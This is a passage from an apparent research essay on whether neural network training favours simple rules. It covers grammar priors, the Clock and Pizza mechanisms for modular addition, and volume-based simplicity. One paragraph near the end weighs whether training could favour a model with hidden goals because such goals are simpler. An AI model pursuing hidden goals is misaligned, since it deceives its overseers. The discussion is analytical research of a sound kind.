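A grammar here is a list of productions that each expand one symbol into others, as when a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A grammar's prior probability depends on the choices needed to write it down: how many symbols it has, how many productions each symbol gets, and what each production contains. For the more varied dataset, the hierarchical grammar needed 25 symbols and 38 productions, while the linear grammar needed 41 symbols and 63 productions. The linear grammar builds sentences strictly from left to right, so it cannot reuse one description of a noun phrase wherever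 a noun phrase occurs.

This comparison changes what has to be described. The linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", is a shorter instruction for forming questions than "move the auxiliary of the main clause", but a description of whole sentences can be longer if it uses the linear rule. The researchers suggest that this is why networks trained to predict every word were the most likely to follow hierarchical rules. If so, the ranking depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. Even these networks averaged only about 76 percent on unfamiliar questions over five seeds, so training on this objective did not make every run agree.

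The order of the grammars held under all 49 settings of the prior that the researchers tried, but it was less robust to a better search for short grammars. A grammar written by hand gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. When an algorithm merged and trimmed the grammars, the hierarchical grammar's lead fell from about 330 bits to about 97 on the varied dataset, and from about 24 bits to about 6 on the less varied one. On the less varied dataset, the trimmed grammar was also no longer hierarchical, because it had begun to generate sentences that only the linear rule allows.

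On both datasets, transformers behaved as the posteriors of the original grammars would suggest. The researchers present this as a correlation and do not claim that the networks contain grammars. The result is encouraging for the simplicity view, but two datasets are too few to show that a grammar's length in bits predicts how many runs will follow each rule.

### When two runs count as the same

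Measures such as circuit size apply to a network's mechanism, so using them requires deciding when two mechanisms are versions of the same one. Researchers have disagreed about this for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name Clock to the angle-adding method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described a second method, the Pizza.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the direction of the midpoint gives the answer. The Clock requires the network to multiply, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary layers compute easily. The Pizza's weakness is that two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where its direction is hard to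 read. For numbers a and b, modulus p and frequency k, its signal shrinks by a factor of

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)|.

A network's confidence should therefore depend on the distance between a and b if it uses the Pizza but not if it uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues used this test and a second one to classify networks, and found that standard transformers were Clocks and transformers with attention fixed to be uniform were Pizzas. As they varied the strength of attention between these extremes, networks changed sharply from one method to the other. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves.

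Two replies followed in 2025. McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas carry out the same abstract algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a rough group of candidates, and a handful of frequencies together leave only the right one. They compare this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which two remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On this account, the two methods are like two programs that implement the same search with different data structures.

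Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two kinds of network don't differ much even in their implementation. Across hundreds of trained networks, they studied all the units that share a frequency as a group. In the first layer after attention, both kinds arranged the pairs of numbers in nearly the same disc, the shape that the Pizza method predicts. One of the Clocks that Zhong and colleagues published also had this shape. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training. The evidence is strongest for the first layer, because McCracken and colleagues found terms resembling angle addition in the later layers of deeper transformers.

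With a modulus of 59 there are 3,481 possible input pairs, and every network that gets them all right computes the same function, so the dispute is only about mechanism. Whether two runs agree depends on the level of description. They give the same answers and perhaps share an abstract algorithm, but they usually use different frequencies. If the level is chosen after seeing the results, a defender of the simplicity prior can dismiss any difference as an implementation detail, and a critic can find a difference between any two runs. This is harder to do with the parenthesis networks, because a network that accepts "())(" and one that rejects it give different answers.

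### Simplicity by definition

There are so many measures and levels of simplicity that a defender of a strong simplicity prior can nearly always find a combination under which the learned rule is the simplest. At the extreme, "simple" just means "what training prefers", which makes the claim that training prefers simple rules true by definition.

Carlsmith warns against something similar, which he calls trivial simplicity, where a hypothesis is treated as simpler because it has a higher prior probability. Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a thousand people in a town. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call it simpler for that reason. But then Occam's razor, the claim that simpler hypotheses are more probable, would be true by definition. It is informative only if simplicity is defined separately from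 probability.

The volume measure comes close to this. Let V(f) be the volume of f, and define the complexity of f as −log₂ V(f). The prior is then

P(f) = V(f) = 2^(−complexity of f),

which has a sharpness of exactly 1 for every possible network. Mingard and colleagues' network with unusually large initial weights mostly produced complicated functions, and by this definition it too would have a sharp simplicity prior. If training also samples by volume, then

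share following B / share following A = V(B) / V(A).

A 50–50 split means the two rules have equal volumes, and a 90–10 split means one has nine times the volume of the other. Since the split measures the prior, no split could be evidence against the prior.

The volume account includes two claims that could be false. The first is that training samples rules in proportion to their volume, which Mingard tested by estimating volumes without gradient descent. The second is that rules with large volumes are also short by a measure that doesn't depend on the weights. Mingard and colleagues found such a relation in a small network using the Lempel-Ziv measure. The argument from divergence challenges the second claim, which is the one that deserves the name "simplicity".

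A measure of simplicity can rank rules correctly without showing how much more probable a simpler rule is. Carlsmith considers Hubinger's question of whether training might favour a system with hidden goals because such goals can be simpler. He supposes that a model already has about 2^50 concepts and that giving it a goal means pointing to one of them, which takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion, and he concludes that the advantage is plausibly very small. But under a prior with β equal to 1, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about 10^15 to 1. Only evidence about β can show whether the tiny share of parameters or the large difference in log probability matters for training.

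### What a measure would have to predict

An independent measure of simplicity has to rank the rules before the runs on the ambiguous data begin. It should also give the size of each gap in simplicity, so that one value of β, estimated on some pairs of rules, predicts how runs split between the rules in other pairs. If the measure depends on the architecture, it should predict how those splits change when the architecture changes.

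Training networks on each rule separately, as Marty and colleagues did with image features, partly measures how simple each rule is for a network. For the lookup tables, researchers could give fresh recurrent networks one set of tasks that requires chaining and another in which the combinations are unrelated to the tables, so that only memorizing works. They would then add up the bits each network needs to record the answers as it learns. If chaining takes more bits than memorizing, the defender was right that a short program can be long for a network. If it takes fewer, the failure of 98 percent of the runs is as puzzling as it was when simplicity was measured by the length of a Python program.

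The parenthesis networks allow a sharper test because the rule they tend to learn changes with depth. Researchers could train networks of one, two and three layers, some on strings that only counting fits and others on strings that only nesting fits, and compare the smallest weight norm at which each kind reaches a given confidence. Weight norm can explain the results of Li and colleagues only if nesting needs a smaller norm than counting at two layers and a larger one at three. If counting needs the smaller norm at every depth, a preference for small weights cannot be the reason that weight decay pushed the two-layer networks towards nesting.
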